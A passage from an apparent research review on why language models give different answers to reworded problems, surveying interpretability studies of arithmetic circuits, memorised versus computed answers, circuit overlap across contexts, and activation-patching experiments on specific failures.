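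Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. With B for the largest possible loss and Δ for the difference between the training and test distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B · Δ + a term that shrinks with more data

If the test consists entirely of a combination that was missing from training, Δ is 1, and the theorem's upper bound on the loss is at least 2B. Every model satisfies that bound, because no loss can exceed B. The theorem is therefore consistent with the failure on shift–shift but doesn't predict it.

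The size of the models is another reason for caution. Those trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and the smallest are tiny even by 2019 standards. Zhao and colleagues address this by also testing pretrained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and report the same dependence on the training distribution. The narrow data may matter more than the size, because a much larger model could also rely on three stored recipes.

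After fine-tuning on a very small portion of the missing kind of data, about 0.015%, the model quickly learned to generalise. This suggests that it reused circuits it already had, which favours sharing over fragmentation.

### Learning from wrong answers

None of these experiments shows how memorised answers and a general method coexist in one model. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied this by including false answers in the training data, which a model can only memorise. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random false answer. They trained a second model on two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some false answers.

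Both models eventually scored almost perfectly on the correctly labelled training examples, the falsely labelled ones and new problems. The addition model first gave the correct answers to the falsely labelled problems, although it had never seen those answers. It switched to the false answers only later, which reverses the usual order in grokking.

Du and colleagues then compared two explanations. In the first, the model switches between separate mechanisms and skips the addition when given a memorised problem. In the second, it always does the addition and then overrides the result. The first explanation is close to claims 1 and 3, and it implies that the correct answer should not appear anywhere inside the model when it outputs a memorised false one.

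The addition model seems to calculate the true sum before it gives a false answer. Du and colleagues read off the model's preferred first digit of the answer after each layer. At the second-to-last reading, this digit matched the correct answer for about 50% of the falsely labelled problems and the false answer for about 10%. After the final layer, the shares were about 0% and 100%.

The memorised answers also depend on the general method. To answer the question about Adam by reasoning, a model has to work out that his mentor is Drew and then find Drew's crush. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from the model's vectors, the model also became much worse at producing the memorised false answer, although simply recalling that answer wouldn't require information about Drew. The drop was smaller than for questions the model answered by reasoning.

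For addition, Du and colleagues traced the override to small changes in individual neurons. One neuron responds strongly when the sum is between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, so it should respond to 3,536 + 4,028, which equals 7,564. Its activation on this problem was 2.07 before the model memorised the false answer 6,108 and 0.18 afterwards, although its overall pattern stayed largely the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations, the model lost many of its memorised answers but could still add.

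This is good evidence against the idea that memorised answers have a separate circuit. Du and colleagues also measured the overlap between the two circuits, but this is weaker evidence because their models had only four or eight layers with four attention heads each, and any two circuits in such a small network are likely to share components. The experiments with Drew and the restored activations are stronger because they show that the memorised answers depend on particular intermediate results or on small changes to existing neurons.

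A follow-up paper, *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), used far more false answers. Even when about 80% of the answers were wrong, the networks recovered the correct rule internally, but fitting the false answers suppressed it in their output. Splitting the network into parts could improve generalisation, though the same neurons still encoded both the memorised answers and the rule.

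These results are limited evidence about brittleness for two reasons. A random false answer is an isolated exception, not a method that covers part of a task. The "general" method for addition also relied on neurons that each respond to certain ranges of sums, so it may consist of many pieces, even though the memorised exceptions were not separate from it.

Du and colleagues also suggest that if a small change of wording disrupts a memorised answer, the model falls back on the one it has calculated. If they are right, the change would turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is an unusual kind of flip. In Tom's problem, changing "$5" to "5 dollars" had the opposite effect.

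### From small models to large ones

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers know all the training data, but this requires data much simpler than ordinary text, which is their main weakness. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024) warn in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* that most tests of this kind use synthetic data and may miss the variety and complexity of real problems. A large language model learns arithmetic from textbooks, receipts, news stories and programs. If variety encourages a shared mechanism, as the experiments with taxi routes and with Wang and colleagues' facts both suggest, a large model may be less fragmented than a small one trained on a single kind of example.

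Sinha and colleagues also distinguish several abilities that people often treat as one. One is combining known parts in new ways, which Wang and Zhao tested. Another is handling longer problems than those in training, where GPT-3 failed at multiplication. A third is giving the same answer when a synonym replaces a word. Tom's problem tests this third ability, which the survey describes as less explored. Zhao and colleagues also varied the format of the question and report that reasoning becomes unreliable as the test moves further from the training data, but an unfamiliar format is a harder test than the wording "5 dollars".

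Some findings have counterparts in large models. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits in which seat. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined all the seats, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated sets of clues with the same meaning alike. The taxi results show that a low score on such a test can have causes other than incoherent knowledge, so GPT-4's score shows similar behaviour but is not evidence of the same mechanism.

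The explanation for the failure to combine facts is the most likely to carry over to large models, because it depends on an architecture they share. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that large language models often complete the first step of a two-step question internally but not the second. Writing down "Michelle" should help, since the model can then look up her birth year starting from the lowest layer. The small models in the studies by Wang and Du could not do this because both teams required an answer without written steps.

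## Whether a skill uses one circuit or many

Developers have published the weights of many language models, so anyone can test claim 1, that a model holds one skill in several separate circuits, by recording what happens inside a model while it does a sum. Addition is a good place to start because two research teams examined it in some of the same models and described it very differently.

### Finding a circuit by swapping parts

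In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic. One of their prompts was "226 − 68 =", which the model completes with 158. They used activation patching to replace the activation of a single attention head or MLP block with its activation from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if the swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. They repeated this for every head and MLP block at every position, and averaged the effects over 100 problems for each of the four basic operations.

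The components with large effects make up the proposed circuit. To check it, they kept only those components working normally and replaced the activations of all others with averages over many arithmetic problems. The share of the model's performance that survives is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Each term is a score for the correct answer, and "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, so it accounted for nearly all of the model's success. It contained most of the MLP blocks but only a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The answer could be read at the last position from layer 16 onwards, halfway through the model.

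Researchers usually look for circuits using problems that the model solves, as Nikankin and colleagues did, so these circuits describe how the model succeeds rather than how it fails. Whether two skills appear to share a circuit also depends on the size of the parts being compared. An MLP block in Llama3-8B contains thousands of neurons, so two skills can use the same block without using the same neurons.

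### Two accounts of 35 + 47

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One, for example, was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the model uses a *bag of heuristics*, a collection of simple rules whose effects add up, rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

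Suppose three invented neurons respond to 35 + 47. One boosts answers from 75 to 90, one boosts even numbers, and one boosts numbers that end in 2. Real neurons would not have equal effects, but the table shows how the three contributions could single out the right answer.

| Possible answer | From 75 to 90 | Even | Ends in 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
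| 72 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 81 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No single neuron encodes the answer. If a neuron for answers from 65 to 74 were active instead of the first one, the model would answer 72. This would look like a failure to carry the 1, but the model does not add by carrying digits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a roughly as

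B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

multiplied by a matrix that places these nine values in the model's much larger vector space. The first value puts the number on a line. Each pair of cosine and sine puts it on a clock face, where the hand goes all the way round every T steps. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

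To add 35 and 47, the model adds their positions on each clock. On the clock with 10 hours, 35 is at 5 and 47 is at 7. These add to 12, which is 2 on this clock, so the answer ends in 2. On the clock with 100 hours, the positions add to 82. This clock would be enough for sums below 100 if the vectors were perfectly precise, but 82 and 83 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the clock with 10 hours, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

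In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. This is a version of the trigonometric mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found in small networks that had grokked.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with a different first number and inserted activations for the original number. Inserting the complete activations raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Inserting only the part that fits the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of about the same size. Removing the helix from the number's vector hurt addition roughly as much as removing the entire vector.

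The helix was less successful with other operations. When the task was multiplying a number by 1.5, the complete activations raised the score by 7.86, the statistical summary by 6.65 and the helix by only 5.16. The models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. GPT-J's representation also changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it treats three-digit numbers differently. This hints at fragmentation by number size, though a different representation doesn't have to mean a separate circuit for adding.

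### Whether the accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their accounts seem compatible. They agree that a few attention heads move the numbers and the MLP blocks do most of the calculation. Nikankin and colleagues describe when single neurons are active, while Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the vectors that these neurons read and write.

A neuron that reads the clock with 10 hours responds to every sum that ends in a particular digit, and one that reads the line responds to large sums or to small ones. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together such neurons could carry out the clock method. In Du and colleagues' addition model, one neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. This fits the idea, because the two ranges are 5,000 apart, as they would be if the neuron read a clock with 5,000 hours.

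Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out the clock method or are a loose collection. Nikankin and colleagues had already considered earlier evidence for clock-like features and regarded them as one part of a more complex mechanism. Neurons that jointly carry out the clock method should cover all sums evenly, whereas a loose collection should leave gaps where too few neurons favour the right answer. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%, so GPT-J at least has gaps of some kind. However, GPT-J could also make errors if it computed the clock rotations correctly but decoded the answer from them badly.

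Neither account includes a choice among circuits, and this matters more for the subgraph explanation. The bag of heuristics does consist of many narrow pieces, as claim 1 says, but several of them contribute to every sum, and the model errs when their total favours the wrong number. This is the case described earlier in which all circuits run at once and the strongest contribution wins. It gives little support to claim 3, at least in the version with a switch, and makes claim 4 hard to apply, because there is no single correct circuit that the model could have run instead.

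Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were not important for the other three. But addition and division are different skills, so this separation is not fragmentation of a single skill. They also found that the heuristics developed gradually and explained most of the model's arithmetic from early in training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

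Both studies used sums written in digits with no surrounding text. To find out whether a model has separate circuits for different contexts, researchers have to change the context and look for the circuit again.

### The same name circuit in longer prompts

A well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*. The researchers who discovered the circuit report that some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

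In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) made this method useless by adding "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice. In a second version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", which makes Mary the most repeated name. They looked for the circuit again in each version. Both times, the circuit had all the original heads and added only some connections from the extra words. Its connections overlapped with the original's by 92% in the first version and 85% in the second.

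The model did get worse, however. The score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" fell from 3.5 in the original prompts to 2.1 with one extra sentence and 1.2 with two. These differences are log-odds, so the typical odds in favour of the right name fell from about 33 to 1 to about 3 to 1. The model used the same heads in all three cases, so a change of context can seriously weaken an answer without the model using a different circuit.

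Nainani and colleagues also ran the original circuit alone on the longer prompts, and it outperformed the whole model, with a score difference of 3.2 on the prompts with two extra sentences. The way they isolated the circuit caused this success, which had seemed to show that the circuit was more general than its supposed method. They had replaced activations on all other paths with averages, including the paths that would have carried information about the repeated "Mary" to the heads. Only the path from the second "John" remained, so the circuit always suppressed the right name. A circuit's success in a new context may therefore depend partly on how researchers isolated it.

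### Different circuits for different sums

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found much larger differences in addition. He divided sums into 64 groups by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each group, he ranked every connection in Gemma-2-2b by its estimated importance. If two groups use the same circuit, their rankings should be similar.

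The rankings formed about five families: sums whose numbers had the same number of digits, sums whose numbers differed in length by one digit, sums with a longer first number, sums with a longer second number, and sums with a single-digit second number. It is surprising that the order of the numbers matters if the model has a general method, because swapping them doesn't change the answer.

The model's accuracy also depended on the order of the numbers. It solved 70% of sums in which a six-digit number came first and a two-digit number second, but only 47% when the order was reversed. It solved 22% of sums of two eight-digit numbers but 3% when the second number had only six digits, so the number of digits is not the only cause of difficulty. Sun takes the different circuits and uneven accuracy together as a sign that the model has not fully learned the rules of addition.

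But the number of families depends on the correlation threshold. Sun put two groups in the same family if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6 or if a chain of such correlations connected them. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 groups belonged to one family, from which he concludes that some components matter for addition in general. Near 1, almost every group was its own family. The results can be correctly described as either one addition circuit with variations or five circuits with shared parts, so they don't establish which the model has.

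Sun's other main test is closer to Tom's problem, because it includes changing the format without changing the meaning. The small model phi-1.5 had to evaluate expressions such as "not True". Adding parentheses, as in "(not (True))", doesn't change the correct answer when "not" is the only operator. But it lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, and the model often reversed its answer. The rankings of connections also differed significantly between expressions with and without parentheses. The subgraph explanation predicts both the large loss of accuracy and the apparent change of circuit.

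The rest of the experiment makes this less convincing. When the expressions also contained "and" or "or", the rankings again differed with and without parentheses, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. Sun explains that parentheses can change the meaning of those expressions, so a good model should process them differently. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a change of circuit can accompany success as well as failure, and we can't predict which from the ranking alone.

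Sun also asked two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9b, whether statements about sport were plausible. When the prompt led them to write out their steps, they became more accurate, and the rankings of their components became more similar across samples of the data. This fits the idea that written steps let a model reuse the same components. But the samples were drawn at random from one kind of question, as Sun acknowledges, so the rankings may only have become less noisy.

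### When different circuits do the same thing

Sun notes that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure. He still considers this a flaw in the model, because duplicates are wasteful. But the duplicates might not exist, because the method for finding circuits could return a different subgraph each time even if the model always computes the answer in the same way.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a simple copying task to test whether a skill uses one circuit or many. The model reads five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and it has to produce the sixth. The task calls for the same method whether the words are rare or common. The researchers made four sets of prompts, each with words of a different frequency, plus a mixed set, and looked for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million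 to 1.4 billion parameters. Their search procedure goes through a model's connections and removes each one that barely affects the output. They ran it three times per set in each model, using fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words had an overlap of only 0.37, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits for the same kind of word had an overlap of 0.39, so the low overlap is little evidence that the model has special circuits for rare and common words. The gap between the two figures was small but statistically reliable, so word frequency did have some influence on which connections the search kept.

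Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other sets. In the largest model, average accuracy was 88% on the set a circuit came from and 86% on the others. The researchers also added the connections found only for one kind of word to the core that all the circuits shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that kind of word and 73 points on the others. A larger core, made of connections found in at least three of the five circuits, recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in all models but the smallest. The researchers call this pattern *phantom specialization*.

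The likely cause is redundancy. Suppose information can travel from one head to another by two routes, and either is enough. The search can remove one route without changing the output, but then it has to keep the other. A tiny difference in the prompts can change which route it removes first, so two runs can produce different circuits even though the model uses both routes for every prompt.

In the largest model, circuits transferred less well from common words to rare ones (72%) than from rare words to common ones (92%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits for common words. When they repeated the main tests on a grammar task, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are", the circuits again worked well across frequencies, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

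Another test copied the final position's vector from a prompt with common words into one with rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time. The copying worked best near the last layers, where the vector may already contain the finished answer. The result shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for both kinds of word, but it is weak evidence about how the model found the answer.

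The only real effect of frequency was that the models settled on a common word after about 61–72% of their layers, but on a rare word after 78–90%. So an unusual input can delay a circuit's answer without activating a different circuit.

Perhaps the tests can't detect separate circuits. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that requires two methods. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six of the ten models, they confirmed that removing attention heads ruined the copying but left the table lookup intact, and that removing MLP blocks did the opposite. Claim 1 predicts this pattern for the two forms of Tom's problem.

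In these six models, circuits for the same method had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different methods had an overlap of 0.21, and accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 58% when researchers ran one on the other's prompts. So training can produce two circuits with a switch between them, and the tests can detect this. But these models needed two methods because copying and looking up a table are different computations, whereas a model that reads "5 dollars" doesn't need a second method of multiplying.

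The study could have missed fragmentation on a finer scale. It treats a connection as one unit at all positions in the text, and it does not look for separate features inside a head or an MLP block.

### Shared parts and separate neurons

Shared components do not prove that a model has only one mechanism, just as different circuits do not prove that it has several. Li and Subramani (2026) show why in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They examined five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, completing sentences about John and Mary, and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated which 10% of the components mattered most. They defined the task's circuit as the components in this top 10% for at least half of the examples.

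They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons. The table gives results from one of their two estimation methods.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's important components that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

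When circuits were made of attention heads and MLP blocks, examples mostly used the same components, whether they came from the same task or different ones. Removing one task's circuit damaged performance on the other tasks about as much as on that task, presumably because every task needs these components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were whole MLP blocks. An MLP block can hold separate neurons for many skills, so a shared block is weak evidence that two circuits work in the same way.

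Addition was a partial exception, as it seems to have some components of its own even at this coarse level. Li and Subramani separated the components that addition shared with another task from those that only addition used. Removing the addition-only components eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

Single neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's neurons did far more damage to that task than to the others, but very few of the same neurons mattered from one example to the next. For addition, we would expect this low overlap under both accounts of 35 + 47, so it need not mean that almost every problem has its own circuit. A neuron that favours answers from 75 to 90 matters for 35 + 47 but not for 12 + 9, even if all the neurons together form one general method. In Gemma-2-2B, features were about as specific to a task as neurons were,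 and only slightly more consistent across examples.

The estimation method also made a large difference. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone comparing circuits from two studies that used different methods could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between models or contexts.

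This slightly weakens the conclusion from the name circuit in GPT-2, because Nainani and colleagues relied partly on finding the same heads in every version of the prompt. But they also compared connections and checked that most of the heads still attended to the same words, so their result is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a list of shared components would be.

Sun's families of sums are harder to interpret because he did not run the circuit for one family on the sums of another. The families could therefore be a product of the search, like the apparent circuits for rare and common words. Accuracy does differ between the two orders of the same sum, but a shared circuit could also cause this, for example if the model lines up the digits less reliably when the shorter number comes first.

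The expressions with parentheses would make a good test case, because the parentheses change the format but not the meaning, and phi-1.5 often fails on them. Researchers could run the circuit for "not True" on "(not (True))", and the other way round. If each circuit worked only in its own format, phi-1.5 would have two circuits for one skill, as in claim 1. If both circuits did about equally well in each format, the apparent change of circuit would also be illusory, and the errors would need a different explanation.

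## Tracing a failure inside the model

A model could have one circuit for prices like "$5" and another for prices like "5 dollars" without using the wrong one. The subgraph explanation also requires the format to activate a circuit that doesn't fit the problem (claim 3), and it predicts that running the right circuit would remove the error (claim 4). To test these claims, researchers have to find out what produced a particular wrong answer.

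### What would demonstrate misselection

For Tom's problem, researchers would have to show that the failing run uses a circuit that is right for another kind of prompt. The wrong answer, 45, would be correct if Tom had bought one notebook, so the circuit might normally handle single purchases. They would then force the model to run the circuit from the "$5" version on the "5 dollars" version, which should change the answer to 30. An equally large change to unrelated activations should leave the answer at 45.

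Researchers need to identify the circuit the model used in the failing run, because it may have used the right circuit with a wrong input. A repair may also be luck, since almost any disturbance can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal probabilities, so researchers need to try an unrelated change for comparison.

### What activation patching can show

In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), researchers copy one activation from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to change it in this context. Researchers usually repeat the test across many layers and positions.

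Researchers learn little from a success in the first few layers. The vector at a word there contains little more than the word itself, so replacing it is almost the same as editing the prompt. Copying the vectors for "$5" into an early layer of the "5 dollars" run should make the model answer 30, but this only confirms that it can solve the "$5" version, which we already knew.

In late layers, the copied vector may contain the finished answer. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), models had to complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the researchers copied in activations from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor". In early layers the patch worked at the word "actor", and in late layers it worked at the final token. Patches in middle layers therefore reveal the most about how a model chooses a circuit, but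 even there one vector can contain both that choice and the numbers in the problem.

Patching from a different problem, such as Ana's, can separate the two. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) includes a similar control for a different task. Each prompt gives a familiar word a new definition, and the word's usual meaning makes the model less sure of the right answer. Patches from a matching prompt with a more neutral word restored nearly all of the lost confidence, but patches from another item did not. The successful patches therefore carried information specific to the item, not just a general way of handling definitions.

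A patch should also leave other prompts alone. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested this by copying a vector from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly into two others, one where the constraint still applies and one where it had been removed. To meet the criterion for success, which was set in advance, the patch had to change the ratio between the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting wrong one by a factor of more than 2.7 where the constraint applied, and by no more than that where it didn't.

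Word problems add another difficulty, because the model may still go wrong three lines after a patch corrects the next token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) therefore has the model rewrite its whole answer after each patch and scores the new answer.

### Sixty failures in each of three models

Han and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Tom's problem. Their rewritten numbers include changing "$5" to "5 dollars". For the first 60 flips in each model, they copied vectors from the original run into the failing run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two prompts differ. They also switched off the attention or MLP part of each layer. Finally, they tried to repair all the flips by adding a *steering vector* to the model's activations. This vector is the average difference between the activations for original and altered problems.

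| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, all 677 pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Repaired by switching off one MLP | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Repaired by a steering vector | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the cause of a failure is localised in Llama-3, where the disturbance passes through a narrow pathway, but is spread across many layers in the other two models.

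The near-zero results for patching are puzzling. In the earliest layers, this patch almost undoes the edit, so it should restore the right answer in nearly every case, whatever caused the failure. The wide spread of the disturbance in later layers doesn't explain the results, because an early patch would leave hardly any disturbance to spread.

A technical cause seems more likely. "$5" and "5 dollars" put the digit in different places, and if one version has more tokens, every later word shifts position. A vector copied from the same position may then belong to a different word. Han and colleagues do not explain in the main text how they lined up the two prompts. They say they focused on the position of the answer, so they may have missed errors in earlier written steps.

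The 43 repairs in Llama-3 have the opposite problem. When Han and colleagues retrained only the layers their analysis had singled out, they chose layers 3 to 5 of 32. This suggests that much of the recovery came from early layers, where a repair proves little.

Switching off an MLP is more interesting because it adds no information from the original prompt, yet it repaired 29 of Qwen's 60 failures. We would expect this if the MLP belonged to a wrong circuit. But Han and colleagues tried all 28 layers and counted a repair if any of them worked. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, the share of failures repaired would be

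1 − 0.977²⁸ ≈ 0.48

which is almost exactly what they found. The successes were more concentrated than that, with an average of 2.15 successful layers per failure. This could mean that some MLPs really did cause errors, or that some problems were so close to a tie that many disturbances could tip them back. Equally large random changes would have helped to tell these apart.

The steering vector is a better test of a simple switch. If the format produced the same signal in every problem, adding the average difference should have reversed most of the flips, but it reversed at most 12.2%. This is evidence against a single switch for all problems, although averaging over many kinds of edit may have obscured the signal.

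Han and colleagues also measured how far apart the two runs' predictions were after each layer. At layer 4 of Mistral, this difference was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for stable ones, and at the last layer it was 9.9 times as large. This looks more like a small disturbance growing than a switch between two separate computations, but an early switch could also have effects that build up gradually.

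The main text doesn't give the models' accuracy on the original problems or the number of flips from wrong to right, and there is no comparison with other harmless edits. Mistral went from right to wrong on 63.1% of the number pairs, so it solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the variants, a fall of at least 26 points. That is surprisingly large, given that most models in *Brittlebench* lost less than one point when questions were paraphrased. Some of the flips may be scoring errors, for example if "5 dollars" in the question led Mistral to write "30 dollars" where the scoring program expected a bare number.

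### Whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, comes closer to the demonstration, but with only one question. Llama-3.1-8B correctly says that 9.8 is bigger than 9.11 when the prompt ends in "Answer:", but gets it wrong when the prompt uses the form "Q: … A:". Copying the output of layer 10's attention heads from the successful run into the failed run repaired the error, and copying it in the other direction caused the error. Doing the same in layer 9 or 11 had no effect. Within layer 10, any eight even-numbered heads were enough, while all 16 odd-numbered heads together had no effect, so Sandoval did test equally large changes that failed to repair the error.

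The error also fits the subgraph explanation. A circuit that compares 11 with 8 would give the right answer for software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.8. Sandoval did not check whether the failing run uses the same components as questions about software versions. He found that the two formats activated many of the same features at different strengths, and he concluded that the format reconfigures shared components instead of activating a separate circuit. If he is right, the failure is misselection only in the sense that the model activates shared components at the wrong strengths.

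There are other reasons why the finding needs replication before anyone builds on it. Both prompts asked the same question, so the patch may have carried information about which number is bigger rather than how to compare them. The 1,000 successful trials repeated one prompt with no randomness, so they amount to little more than a single trial. Sandoval tried four other pairs of numbers, but three caused no error in either format, and the patch failed on the fourth. The split between even and odd heads is also strange, because a transformer treats all its heads the same way, whatever their index.

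### Errors that the known circuit does not make

Neither Han nor Sandoval identified the circuit behind the wrong answers. Existing circuits may not help much, because researchers have mostly judged them by how well they reproduce a model's overall performance, which can hide a failure to reproduce its mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences about John and Mary. With all other activations replaced by averages, the circuits agreed with the full model on 97–99% of the prompts it got right but only 11–42% of those it got wrong. On the other prompts the model got wrong, the circuits gave the right name.

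Zhang and colleagues then added attention heads at selected positions in the original, hand-built circuit to find what it was missing. They tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers barely fell. Random additions of the same size helped less.

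In the traced cases, the added heads caused errors by changing the inputs of heads already in the circuit. In one example, they changed what the name-copying heads attended to, so the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The error came from a disturbed input to a known circuit, which is evidence against misselection, although a defender of that explanation could call the extra heads a competing circuit. GPT-2 small is an old model, and these were ordinary errors rather than answers that changed when the prompt was reworded. Still, the study shows that researchers can trace particular errors and check their findings on new ones.

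### One extra word

Even one irrelevant word changes what happens inside a model. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of each of 900 questions about mathematics, science and other subjects. The word was polite, random (such as "banana") or insulting. Seven models had to answer with a single token. Random words lowered all seven models' accuracy, for instance from 59% to 46% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 65% to 60% for GPT-5-nano.

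But a model limited to a single token can't write out its working, even on GSM8K problems. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller. Gemini's accuracy fell only from 79% to 78% with random words. Of the 35 comparisons between a model's normal accuracy and its accuracy with one type of added word, only 4 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

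For three small models, Shimgekar and colleagues also drew *attribution graphs*, which estimate how strongly each internal feature influences the answer. They called the quarter of features whose activations varied least across the added words "core" nodes, and the quarter that varied most "variant" nodes. On science questions, adding a random word lowered the average influence of core nodes from 3.40 to 2.52 and raised that of variant nodes from 0.86 to 1.32. They suggest that added words may divert computation from stable reasoning pathways.

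Part of this result follows from how the nodes are defined. If we pick the features whose activations vary most, added words will naturally change them a lot. The average change was 202% for variant nodes, 122% for randomly chosen ones and 41% for core nodes. The most variable features are also likely to include those that represent the added words themselves. The strongest features in the study's examples include one for "please", one for "banana" and several for insults, and such features are largely inactive until the word appears. A model with a perfect general mechanism would also have them, because it would still need to represent the word "banana".

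Shimgekar and colleagues selected the nodes by activation alone, so the shift in influence is not automatic in this way, but it was much less distinct. Influence changed by an average of 40% for core nodes, 45% for random nodes and 49% for variant nodes, and on one of the three sets of questions it changed less for variant nodes than for core nodes. On the science questions, core nodes still had almost twice as much influence as variant nodes after a random word, and the fall in core nodes' influence was not statistically significant.

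These averages cover all the questions, so they don't show whether the shift was larger where a model went wrong. The study also includes no attempt to reverse the shift. Researchers could switch off the "banana" feature and see whether the right answer returned, then compare that with switching off an equally active feature unrelated to the added word. Without such tests, the attribution graphs are weak evidence for misselection, because they show that the internal computation changes, which we would expect under any explanation of brittleness.

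### Facts stored in the wrong layers

A model may also have the right knowledge and a suitable circuit but fail to connect them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six models on new facts, such as which protein is present in embryos and which drug targets that protein. The models recalled about 99% of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 8–18% of the questions that required combining two facts, such as "Which drug targets the protein found in embryos?"

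Dai and colleagues then used *self-patching*, which copies a vector from one layer of the model into another while the prompt stays the same. They copied the vector at the name or term the question starts from, here "embryo". Because the vector comes from the failing prompt, it cannot bring in the solution from a successful run. When they chose the best pair of layers for each question, accuracy rose to 32–54%.

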